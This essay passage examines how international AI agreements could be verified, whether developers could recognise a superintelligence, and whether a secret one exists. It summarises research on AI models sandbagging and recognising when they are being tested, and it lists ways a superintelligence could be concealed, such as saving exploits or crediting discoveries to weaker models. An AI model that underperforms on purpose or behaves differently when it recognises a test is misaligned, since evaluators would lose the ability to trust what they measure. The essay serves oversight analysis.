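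A state could also break an agreement openly. Tom Davidson points out that Plan A would create a vast stock of chips that a government could use for forbidden research if the deal collapsed. A state might do its early experiments in secret, then throw out the inspectors and use the data centres it had declared. In the interview with Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo answers that governments should arrange to destroy the data centres built since the deal if it breaks down. They would have to trust each other to do this just after trust had failed, or put the data centres where the other side could reach them.

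The estimate of 0.1 to 1.4 percent also assumes that the American government does its job well. Epoch's median estimate is that smuggled chips made up about 3 percent of the world's compute in 2025, and the share was possibly 7 percent. These figures aren't directly comparable with the first estimate, because the smugglers faced no inspectors and the United States has plenty of evidence that smuggling took place. The smuggled chips will also become a smaller share as the total grows, and even 1.6 million H100e would be under 1 percent of the stock projected in the scenario for 2029. Still, American officials have never had to account for 98.5 percent of anything like this, and members of the AI Futures Project disagreed about how well they would do.

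### How would rivals check?

Inspectors have to establish that known data centres comply with the rules and that there are no others. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six ways of doing this, called layers, each of which could provide evidence even if the others failed.

1. Security features in the chips keep a record of what they have been doing.
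2. Devices on the network cables copy the data passing between chips, so that inspectors can compare it with what the owner says the chips are doing.
3. Sensors measure power use and similar quantities, to check that the declared work accounts for all the computing.
4. Whistleblowers report violations.
5. Inspectors interview staff.
6. Each state uses its own intelligence services.

The devices would have to analyse this data without revealing the models to the inspectors, or no company would accept them. Baker and colleagues think this is possible but say that a cheat could probably get around the technical layers until engineers have done much more work. The layers that rely on people are closer to ready, but nobody knows how well they would work against a state that chose its staff for loyalty. A device attached to a known data centre also provides no direct evidence about an unknown one.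 Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a useful supplement rather than a layer.

Scher and colleagues at MIRI rely less on new technology and more on physical control. The agreement they propose would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, about a quarter of what DeepSeek used to train R1. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to sit in a monitored building. Inspectors would start on the first day with sites that have the equivalent of more than 10,000 H100s, then reach those above 1,000 by the tenth day, those above 100 by the hundredth, and the rest within two years.

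They also judged which methods would help one state check another's chips at each size:

| Size of cluster | Time to reach 10<sup>24</sup> operations | Satellites and aircraft | Electricity monitoring | Sales records | Whistleblowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100e | 3 hours | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| 10,000 H100e | 28 hours | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
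| 1,000 H100e | 12 days | Somewhat useful | No | Very useful | Very useful |
| 100 H100e | 4 months | No | No | Very useful | Very useful |
| 16 H100e | 2 years | No | No | Very useful | Very useful |

The times assume that the chips run at full speed, which they never quite do. The ratings are the authors' opinions, and no government has tried the scheme. The rating for sales records looks generous given the trouble Epoch had counting smuggled chips, although a government would have far better records. The confidence in whistleblowers rests on the assumption that states would sign such an agreement only if people were already very worried about AI. In that world, an engineer who learned of a secret project might well report it, but the assumption doesn't help find a project that exists today.

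MIRI's scheme is much more intrusive than the one from Baker and colleagues, which covers only projects that use thousands of chips for months. The two schemes have different aims. Baker and colleagues want states to be able to prove, while large-scale development continues, that they tested a model before using it widely, for example. MIRI wants to stop development, so it has to worry about much smaller projects.

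Controlling chips wouldn't be enough, because better algorithms could still get more out of the permitted ones. Scher, who co-wrote the MIRI agreement, therefore lists 28 ways to check whether anyone is doing forbidden research. Eight are aimed at covert projects, with whistleblowers at the top of the list. Scher suggests paying them, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does. It gives people who report fraud 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A state could also offer asylum to a whistleblower's family.

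Some of the other methods are weaker. Scher would like better lie detectors for interviews with researchers and officials, but concedes that scientists haven't shown polygraphs to be reliable. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a precedent for inspections at short notice, though no country has ever used its right to request one.

Research is also much harder to detect than training. Scher cites a study which found that researchers had developed about half of the algorithmic improvements behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less than 8 H100e, which is a single server. No known method could find every server of that kind in the world. But an idea that works in a small experiment often fails in a large one, so a secret project would eventually need enough chips to test its ideas at a larger scale.

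Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, including MIRI's and the one from Baker and colleagues, and found that the proposals focused more on controlling known chips than on finding hidden ones. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, has called on American intelligence agencies to develop ways to monitor foreign compute on their own. Such monitoring would be useful even without an agreement, but the agencies would learn more about a rival's hardware than about its models.

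### Why the traces are shrinking

By the estimate used earlier, algorithms become three times as efficient every year, so the same result takes fewer and fewer chips. According to Scher and Thiergart, chips also do about 1.6 times as much work per watt each year. If both trends continue, the power needed for a given result falls by a factor of

3 × 1.6 = 4.8

every year. A training run that needs a 125-megawatt data centre today would need about 26 megawatts next year and 5.4 the year after. In two years it would go from something that any satellite company can photograph to something below the size that satellites reliably detect.

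These rates are past averages and may not last. If AI systems take over AI research, algorithms could improve much faster. One reader of the AI Futures Project's newsletter expects new kinds of analogue hardware to cut energy use by a factor of a million or more in the 2030s. That is speculative, but even a small part of that saving would undermine every threshold in these proposals.

Projects with far more chips can use the same improvements to build stronger AI, so a state that wants the best AI in the world will still need enormous data centres. Shrinking traces matter most if AI becomes dangerous at a fixed level of ability, because more and more states will be able to reach that level undetected. Nobody knows how much compute the first superintelligence will take. If it takes far more than today's models, building one will be conspicuous at first and become easier to hide each year.

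Splitting a training run among many smaller sites would weaken satellite monitoring further. Scher and Thiergart expect this to become practical for governments, which is one reason they favor tracking chips instead of buildings. So far, the largest such run has reached only about 0.1 percent of the scale of a frontier model, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. A government also could not secretly substitute ordinary devices for AI chips, because training one frontier model would take 5 to 10 percent of the world's phones and computers, according to a Plan A estimate cited in the same essay.

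Koopmanschap and Barten expect that finding hidden chips will become impossible well before the other parts of an agreement fail. Inspectors could still monitor the chips they knew about, and chip factories would remain easier to find than data centres. If governments tracked every new chip from the factory onwards, they would have to search for hidden ones only once, when the agreement began. That search would be easiest while most chips are still in buildings that satellites can see.

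## Would the developers themselves know that they had built one?

A developer can report or hide a superintelligence only if it knows it has one. Nobody can determine a model's abilities by inspecting its weights, so the developer's staff have to give the model tasks and judge the results, much as an outsider would. They can run the model as often as they like and read everything it writes, but they may still disagree about whether it is superintelligent.

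METR ran into this problem when it studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It had far better access than outsiders normally get, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both METR's and Anthropic's researchers were very unsure what to make of it. Whether a model surpasses the best humans in nearly every field is a harder question than how much AI has sped up one company's research.

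### A line that nobody has drawn

Bostrom's definition of superintelligence is fine for philosophy, but a company can't test a model against it. The definition doesn't specify which fields count, how far ahead of humans the system must be, or how many exceptions "practically every" allows.

A numerical threshold can be almost as hard to apply. Anthropic's safety policy has one for "dramatically accelerated progress", which the company crosses when its models are improving twice as fast as they did in the best sustained period before AI contributed much to the research, and automation is a plausible cause. METR estimated that the pace of progress had roughly doubled, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times, as Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). In the same week, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Ajeya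 Cotra, who works at METR but wasn't involved in the study, thought Anthropic had already met it (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026).

The cause of Anthropic's acceleration is also disputed. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist pointed out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, that OpenAI's models also began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced models that reason at length. Nobody attributed that to AI systems doing research, because AI agents weren't good enough yet. Anthropic's acceleration, which came in late 2025, may be the same one-off gain arriving later. If so, Anthropic could have doubled its speed without meeting the second condition.

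### Brilliant at some things, poor at others

Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton business school, described Claude Fable 5.2 as "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI", according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). "Jagged" means that a model excels at some hard tasks and fails at others that seem easier. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the model solved two open problems in black hole physics and, in 30 hours, put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check. But when METR asked frontier models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

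The unevenness also exists within a single field. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, describes hacking challenges on real software and hardware. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 63 percent of the easy challenges, 30 percent of the medium ones, 39 percent of the hard ones and none in the top category, "elite". It did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, which suggests that people are poor judges of what will be difficult for a model.

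A developer could therefore truthfully deny that its model was a superintelligence for as long as the model failed at something. For national security, the label matters less than which abilities are superhuman, because a model that could break into any network would be extremely dangerous even if it couldn't grade a philosophy essay.

### Full marks

When GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, it had perfect scores on three of the world's hardest AI tests, as SiliconANGLE reported in *OpenAI starts rolling out its next-generation GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). One of them, FrontierMath Tier 4, has 50 problems that take most mathematicians several weeks each. A perfect score shows that a model is at least good enough for the test, but not how much better it might be.

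Exam designers often assume that the chance of a right answer is

1 / (1 + exp(−(*a* − *d*))),

where *a* is the candidate's ability and *d* is the difficulty of the question, measured on the same scale. Suppose that all 50 problems are equally difficult. A model whose ability exceeds the difficulty by 5 would get every problem right about 71 percent of the time, and one that exceeds it by 10 would almost always do so. The second model may be far stronger, but both would usually score 100 percent.

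Developers could use harder tests, but these can be difficult to interpret and to run. GPT-6 Astra also scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can exploit flaws in software. On a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months, it scored 39 percent, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a company blog post. Either the newer flaws were harder to exploit, or the model had come across the older ones in its training. Charnock and colleagues note that two of the main tests of AI research and programming need a lot of computing and careful choices of method, and that the best models may soon be too capable for these tests to measure.

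### Who marks the answers?

Once a model is good enough, it makes fewer mistakes than the experts who grade it. Suppose an expert grades answers to yes-or-no questions and is right 95 percent of the time. A perfect model would score 95 percent, because the expert would wrongly mark 5 percent of its answers as mistakes. A second expert who was equally accurate but made unrelated mistakes would score about 90 percent. From these scores, developers could tell that the model was a little better than the expert, but not that it was never wrong.

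METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, has a version of this problem. METR rates each task by how long people take to do it, then works out how long a task a model can usually complete. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, updated the measure with much longer tasks and had to rely on estimates of the human times. The full title adds that capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The method can't rate a task that no human can do, because there is no human time to estimate.

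Examiners can usually check a model's work in mathematics, because a program can verify a proof that no human could have found. They can also judge a model by whether it wins games and whether its forecasts eventually turn out right. But they can't run a war twice to see whether the model's plan was better than the general's. If the plan looked strange, they might not be able to tell whether it was brilliant or a mistake until it was too late to matter.

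### The same model, arranged differently

Elicitation means getting a model to show everything it can do in a test. Testers try different instructions, give the model tools such as a web browser, let it run for longer, switch off safeguards that make it refuse, and sometimes train it further on similar tasks. Any of these can raise the score, so a test result is a minimum estimate of the model's abilities. Charnock and colleagues point out that using more computing power while a model works can raise its effective ability far beyond what its training alone would suggest.

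The most dramatic example is the Navier–Stokes result, for which about 10,000 agents worked 88 hours each, or a century between them. No test of a single model would have predicted the outcome. As a simplified illustration, suppose that one agent has a 1 in 2,000 chance of finding the crucial idea, and that a computer can recognise the idea when an agent finds it. If testers ran the agent 100 times, there would be a 95 percent chance that every run failed, and they would reasonably conclude that the problem was too hard. With 10,000 independent agents, the chance that at least one succeeds is

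1 − (1 − 1/2,000)<sup>10,000</sup> ≈ 99.3 percent.

A developer might therefore already have all the parts of a superintelligence without having put them together in the right way. It couldn't test every arrangement, because each large trial uses chips that it wants for other work. But it wouldn't set up 10,000 agents by accident. Somebody would have to decide to use that much computing power, and would presumably look at the results.

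### Models that recognise a test

All this assumes that the model performs as well as it can. Experiments on sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance, have mostly used models that were told or trained to do it. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) summarises a 2025 experiment in which researchers gave models a broad test of knowledge, told them to aim for particular scores, and compared the results. The models that were best at reasoning and following instructions were also the best at underperforming. The experiment shows that models can underperform when told to, but it doesn't show that they would choose to do so.

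In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a red team prepared five models, some that underperformed in certain conditions and others that were decoys. A blue team couldn't reliably identify which models were sandbagging or on which tasks. Further training on correct answers restored the hidden abilities, but it also raised the scores of some models that weren't sandbagging, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been. This training also requires correct answers, which people may not have for tasks beyond human ability.

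A model that sandbags on its own initiative first has to recognise that it is being tested. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 records of AI at work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which was which. They scored each model by how often it would rate a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would give 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three big American developers in the study did better than its predecessors. The scores also depended on elicitation, falling by up to 0.08 when the researchers used the same questions for every model instead of choosing the best ones for each.

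Recognising a test when asked is different from thinking about it unprompted. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites measurements of a model's internal activity that found signs of test recognition in about 26 percent of problems in a common programming test and 16 percent in a test of destructive coding, but in under 1 percent of real conversations. Models seldom mention this recognition in writing. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that they hardly ever did in its experiments, but notes that written mentions give only a lower bound on how often models recognise tests.

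It is less clear how recognising a test affects a model's behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) surveys earlier work and reports that the effects on safety-related behaviour vary in size and direction. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. It also mentions an outside evaluator who declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the test.

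None of these studies found a frontier model hiding a major ability of its own accord. Most of them concern how well models behave, not how much they can do. A model would also have to start hiding an ability while still learning it, even though training rewards success. That makes a long deception difficult for present models, but it is less reassuring about a system that plans better than its testers.

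### Eight months of hacking tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, simulated networks for practising attacks. Its results changed completely between April and December 2026.

| Cyber range | Model | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones (small company, weak defences) | Claude Mythos Preview, early version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
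| Cooling Tower (industrial control system) | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy (well-defended company) | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 |

The figures for the first two ranges come from *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, on the news site Yellow. Those for Zero Energy come from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

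AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy with the help of a security firm. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that, unlike The Last Ones, it had no planted way in. Both Astra models solved it the first time AISI tried them on it. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

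The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the model's safeguards were off, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave it a head start. But if AISI had stopped every run after five hours, it would have recorded no successes, because GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and its median run took 15.4 hours.

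Much of the suddenness may come from the kind of test. An attack on a network is a chain of steps, and one failure can end it, so steady improvement on the steps looks like a sudden jump in the result. The Last Ones has 32 steps. If a model completes each step 90 percent of the time and can't retry, it finishes the whole chain about 3 percent of the time. That rises to 19 percent if it completes each step 95 percent of the time, and to 72 percent if it completes each step 99 percent of the time.

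Irregular's separate challenges support this explanation. Success on the hard ones rose from 17 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol to 39 percent with GPT-6 Astra, a big improvement but much smaller than a jump from complete failure to complete success. A developer that measured the steps might have seen the change coming, while one that tested only whether the model could break in would have seen it fail every time and then succeed every time.

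### A judgement about biology

Anthropic faced a less clear-cut decision with Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. Anthropic's higher biology threshold concerns help with new kinds of biological or chemical weapons. It can't test for that directly by having somebody build one, so it gave people the model and set them demanding research tasks, including one on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one on rare earths. Specialists then graded their reports.

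*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the main results. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for the earlier Opus 5.5. In one task, 13 of the 16 participants said they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without the model, as did 14 of the 16 in the other. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model was very good at reviewing literature and analysing data, but poor at judging which ideas were new or which technical details mattered. Anthropic decided that the model hadn't crossed the threshold.

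Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, agreed, because the improvement over earlier models was modest. But he complained that Anthropic hadn't made clear what result would have changed its mind. He also expects a future model to suddenly overcome the weaknesses that hold current models back, and wrote, "I am not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance."

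The doubt is reasonable. The 15 days is a guess by graders about work they didn't do, and the participants reported serious practical problems with the software, so the same model might have scored higher with a better setup. The low marks for feasibility are more convincing, since specialists are well placed to spot a plan that wouldn't work. But if poor judgement is the main thing keeping the model below the threshold, fixing it could make many unworkable plans workable at once, as happened with the steps of a cyberattack.

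### Do the trends give enough warning?

A superintelligence would be unlikely to arrive without warning. A company whose models were taking over its research would see experiments finishing faster and staff handing over more of their work. It can also track measures that don't depend on passing a particular test, several of which have been changing quickly.

One measure of progress is the length of the tasks that frontier models can complete, which doubled every four months in METR's original figures. At that pace, going from tasks that take a person a working day to ones that take a working year would require about eight doublings, or 32 months. At twice the pace, it would take 16 months. The updated figures also show exponential growth in some abilities, but models remain weaker at work that needs judgement than at coding.

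Accelerating research may leave developers less time to notice. Cotra calculates that if the present acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. According to Mowshowitz's summary, METR's study found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, so outsiders can't check this finding. And if the acceleration was a one-off gain from better reasoning, as nostalgebraist suspects, it won't compound.

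The third measure is pretraining loss, which began falling much faster at OpenAI in early 2026. The LessWrong user gw suggests in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of ordinary research all at once. Broader indices of ability, based on test scores, haven't broken from their trends in the same way. METR's tentative explanation for the gap, according to Techkoll's Swedish report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), is that models differ in how well they use longer outputs. When the measures disagree like this, a developer can tell that something is changing without knowing how close it is to a superintelligence.

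Developers may not need to know whether a model is superintelligent in order to stop at an agreed point. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that companies set common limits based on loss and other measurements, and not cross each one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea on Anthropic's behalf and agreed that loss helps to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss leaves out reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, so a model could stay within a limit on loss and still gain dangerous abilities during that stage.

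## Does a secret superintelligence already exist?

A secret superintelligence probably does not exist, although nobody outside the companies and governments that might have one can rule it out. A company's leaders might be hiding one, a government might have one, or a developer might have built one without recognising it. Each case would leave different traces, so good evidence against a hidden company system may do little to rule out a hidden government one.

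By early December 2026, nobody had produced public evidence of any of the three. That absence is stronger evidence against a secret superintelligence if one would be unlikely to stay hidden.

### Putting a number on silence

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a belief given new evidence. Suppose somebody initially thinks there is a 2 percent chance that a secret superintelligence exists, then looks for signs of one and finds none. Suppose also that the search would find no signs 10 percent of the time if one existed, and 95 percent of the time if none did. In the other 5 percent, a rumour or an accident would look like a sign of superintelligence.

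Now imagine 10,000 possible worlds. Two hundred contain a superintelligence, and in 20 of those it stays invisible. The other 9,800 don't contain one, and 9,310 of them look quiet. Somebody who sees a quiet world should therefore lower the belief to

20 / (20 + 9,310) ≈ 0.2 percent.

If a real system would stay hidden 60 percent of the time, 120 of the 200 worlds with such a system look quiet, and the probability that one exists falls only to 120 / 9,430, or about 1.3 percent.

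| Chance that a real system stays hidden | Belief after silence | Belief after an apparent sign |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.2% | 27% |
| 60% | 1.3% | 14% |
| 95% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 100% | 2.1% | 0% |

The estimate depends most on the chance that a superintelligence could stay hidden. Raising that chance from 10 to 60 percent makes the estimate six times as large, while the 0.2 percent would barely change if a world without a superintelligence looked quiet only 80 percent of the time. The chance of staying hidden is also the hardest figure to estimate, because the most successfully hidden projects never enter the records. The starting belief matters too. Somebody who began at 10 percent would end at 1.2 percent if the chance of staying hidden were 10 percent, and at 6.6 percent if it were 60 percent.

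A project is also less likely to stay secret the longer it runs. If it has an 80 percent chance of staying hidden each month, it has a 26 percent chance of staying hidden for six months and a 7 percent chance of staying hidden for a year. The lack of any disclosure by December 2026 is therefore strong evidence against a superintelligence completed in 2025, but weak evidence against one completed in November 2026. The later date is also more plausible because AI is improving so fast.

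Silence is weak evidence that a secret superintelligence exists, though some people treat it as proof of how skilled the hiders are. Even if hiding always worked, silence would raise the probability that one exists only from 2 to 2.1 percent (the table's last row), because a world with nothing to hide is nearly as quiet. Someone who believes in perfect hiding would also have to dismiss every apparent leak as a false alarm. Anyone who counts both silence and leaks as support has a theory that can't be tested, because no observation could weaken it.

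### How often do hiders succeed?

Secret weapons programmes are a rough guide to whether a superintelligence could be hidden, and some governments have concealed enormous ones for years. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, then set up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian network of laboratories and factories that developed them. The wider programme employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. American officials suspected the truth, but the Soviet government blamed tainted meat, and some Western scientists accepted that explanation. Western governments grasped the scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain in 1989.

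Iraq also hid a big nuclear weapons programme. In November 1990, American intelligence agencies thought Iraq was unlikely to have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s. After the Gulf War, they discovered that it had been pursuing several methods of enriching uranium and had been much closer to a bomb than almost anyone expected. A presidential commission described this in the *Case Study* chapter of its 2005 report.

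Intelligence services knew about Iran's secret nuclear work before the public did. An exile group revealed the enrichment plant at Natanz in August 2002. In September 2009, the American, British and French leaders announced that Iran was building another plant inside a mountain at Fordow. Their intelligence services had already been watching the site.

Time reported that the commission praised the agencies for discovering Libya's nuclear programme, which Muammar Gaddafi then closed. But according to The Washington Times (2005), the commission also found that they knew "disturbingly little" about the most dangerous programmes elsewhere, including those of Iran and North Korea.

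*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) concludes that for much of the period since the Cold War, a state had little chance of building a nuclear bomb undetected. Producing the uranium or plutonium takes large installations that give off traces. Inspectors concentrate on this stage because the weapon can then be assembled in a small laboratory. Similarly, AI data centres are conspicuous, but the ideas that make them more effective leave almost no visible trace.

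Allison and Herzog describe the contest with a simple index,

*R* = *P* − *D*,

where *P* is the hider's ability to avoid detection and *D* is the detectors' ability to find the project. They set *P* at 20 and *D* at 50 for nuclear weapons today, so *R* is −30 and the detectors are ahead. The numbers are only illustrative, but the model makes a useful point about timing. Commercial technology steadily improves *P*, while *D* tends to jump after a crisis, as when the discoveries in Iraq led to stronger inspection powers. Nuclear inspectors have had decades of such crises to learn from. AI has no international inspectorate at all, so its *D* would start much lower.

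### Reading a silence correctly

A secret project can sometimes be detected because scientists unexpectedly stop publishing. The physicist Georgy Flyorov helped discover a form of fission in 1940, and by 1942 he was a lieutenant in the Soviet air force. He looked through foreign journals for reactions to the discovery and found none. In April 1942 he warned Stalin that Western scientists had stopped publishing on fission.

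Flyorov's inference worked because physicists had published eagerly on fission until 1940, so their silence would have been very surprising without a secret project. But he noticed the same silence in Germany, whose scientists never came close to a bomb. So the missing papers were good evidence that governments cared about fission but poor evidence of how far they had got.

AI companies already publish so little of their best research that an outsider looking for a secret superintelligence would have to watch for an interruption in what they still announce. Anthropic, for example, announced three major mathematical results from unreleased models between 20 November and 2 December 2026. If a company that regularly announced such results suddenly stopped while still buying chips, the change would deserve attention, although a new publicity policy could also explain it.

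### Weapons that weren't there

Intelligence agencies have also overestimated rivals' weapons programs. In the late 1950s, American agencies forecast that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of intercontinental missiles within a few years, and John F. Kennedy campaigned in 1960 on closing the "missile gap". In 1961, after receiving photographs from the new Corona spy satellites, the agencies cut the official estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, when the true number was about four.

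In October 2002, American agencies judged that Iraq had biological weapons, was rebuilding its nuclear programme and probably had up to 500 tons of chemical weapons. *Case Study* says, "These assessments were all wrong."

The error arose partly because analysts had missed Iraq's programme before 1991 and were determined not to be fooled again. They began with the reasonable hypothesis that Saddam Hussein was still hiding weapons, but gradually came to presume it was true and demand proof that he wasn't. When Iraq bought aluminium tubes, most agencies decided they were for enriching uranium, even though they matched the size and material of tubes that Iraq had used in ordinary rockets and declared to inspectors in 1996. When Iraq said the new tubes were for rockets too, analysts called this a cover story. The commission concluded that the analysts had built "a theory that almost could not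 be disproved".

Nearly all the information about Iraq's supposed mobile germ laboratories came from one informant, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. The president's daily briefings made the error worse because they kept returning to the same topics, which gave an impression of growing confirmation even when the reports had a single source. News about AI can mislead in the same way, since one anonymous claim can produce dozens of articles within a day.

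The commission blamed analysts for not admitting how little evidence they had, not for suspecting Iraq or for failing to learn what only a handful of Saddam's advisers knew. The analysts had been more candid in 1997, when they estimated that Iraq would need five to seven years to produce enough material for a bomb but said they couldn't tell whether that period had already begun. People who forecast that superintelligence will follow a year or two after automated AI research have much the same problem knowing whether that period has begun.

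### False alarms about AI

In September 2023, Sam Altman wrote on Reddit that "AGI has been achieved internally", then edited the post to say he was joking. Two months later, OpenAI's board dismissed him, and news broke of a company project called Q*. According to Reuters, researchers had written to the board warning that the discovery could threaten humanity. Many people wondered whether OpenAI had secretly built AGI, but Q* was reportedly solving school mathematics problems at the time. OpenAI did have something new, but it was far less powerful than rumoured.

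DeepSeek's success in January 2025 surprised people for a different reason. Most outsiders hadn't been paying attention, even though DeepSeek had shown a preview of its R1 model in November and published a detailed paper on the model underneath it in December. R1 had been free to download for a week when investors panicked on 27 January and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of market value in a day. Some people then guessed that DeepSeek's success had a hidden cause. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, said he understood that DeepSeek had about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips that it couldn't talk about because of American export controls. Nobody has publicly established that it had them.

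Companies also exaggerate on purpose. On 1 December 2026, Altman told an Amazon conference that OpenAI's next class of models would be the smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AI Progress 'Astonishing', Driving 'New Renaissance'* (2026). Taken literally, that would make them smarter than any person. But he was talking about future models, and he was on stage with the head of a company that sells computing power.

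The table assumes that a world without superintelligence looks quiet 95 percent of the time, which is far too high given how much noise surrounds AI in late 2026. Suppose instead that such a world produces an alarming sign half the time, and that a real system would still stay hidden 10 percent of the time. An alarm would then raise an outsider's estimate that a secret superintelligence exists from 2 percent to about 3.5 percent, instead of the 27 percent in the table. Most frightening stories about AI should therefore change that estimate only slightly, unless they include something that a weaker system could not have done.

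### The signs so far

| Sign | What it might point to | Seen by December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Discoveries with no apparent source | Any of the three | Many striking discoveries, but developers have said which came from their models |
| Cyber operations beyond known models | A state, or an escaped system | Unreleased models have hacked real targets; none of the known attacks required a superintelligence |
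| Unexplained market gains | A company | None publicly known |
| Researchers vanishing in large numbers | A state | None publicly known |
| Large data centres that look idle | A company or a state | Outsiders can't tell |
| Abilities that appear when people use a model differently | An unrecognised system | Yes, in some fields |

None of these signs is conclusive. A careful owner could avoid several of them by trading modestly, saving software flaws instead of exploiting them, and crediting discoveries to a weaker model. Idle-looking data centres are an especially poor test, because outside analysts have located only a small share of the world's AI chips.

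### Could a company's leaders be hiding one?

METR's investigation of Anthropic is the best evidence against the existence of a secret superintelligence. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's team spent 11 weeks examining performance data on released and unreleased models and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimates that Anthropic is moving at twice its earlier pace, and tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI. A company with a superintelligence doing its research would presumably be moving much faster than that.

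METR says it was free to share its main conclusions about risk despite Anthropic's redactions, so it could have warned of a danger without revealing technical secrets. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that models that existed on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, though it thought they might already have crossed an early-warning threshold.

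Lorica notes that METR couldn't freely use Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, so a small, sealed-off group could have hidden a model from it. METR also studied only one company, and its work ended in October.

METR saw both what Anthropic told the public and what it wrote privately. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company said publicly in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In private it thought the factor might plausibly exceed 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its main indicators. Brinsa reasonably objects to the difference in tone. But the company was only slightly too confident about a borderline number, and hiding a superintelligence would require a far bigger deception.

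OpenAI has published figures that point the same way. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists a pretraining loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. In Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, the loss has been falling by about 0.156 a year since February 2026. At that rate, going from 0.76 to the middle of OpenAI's range would take

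(0.76 − 0.69) / 0.156 ≈ 0.45 years,

or a little over five months. On these figures, the company's next big change was still ahead when it had the model at 0.76.

OpenAI could have left out its best model. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) mentions the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the graph might come from how OpenAI measured it, though Mowshowitz doubts this. Anthropic hasn't published comparable figures.

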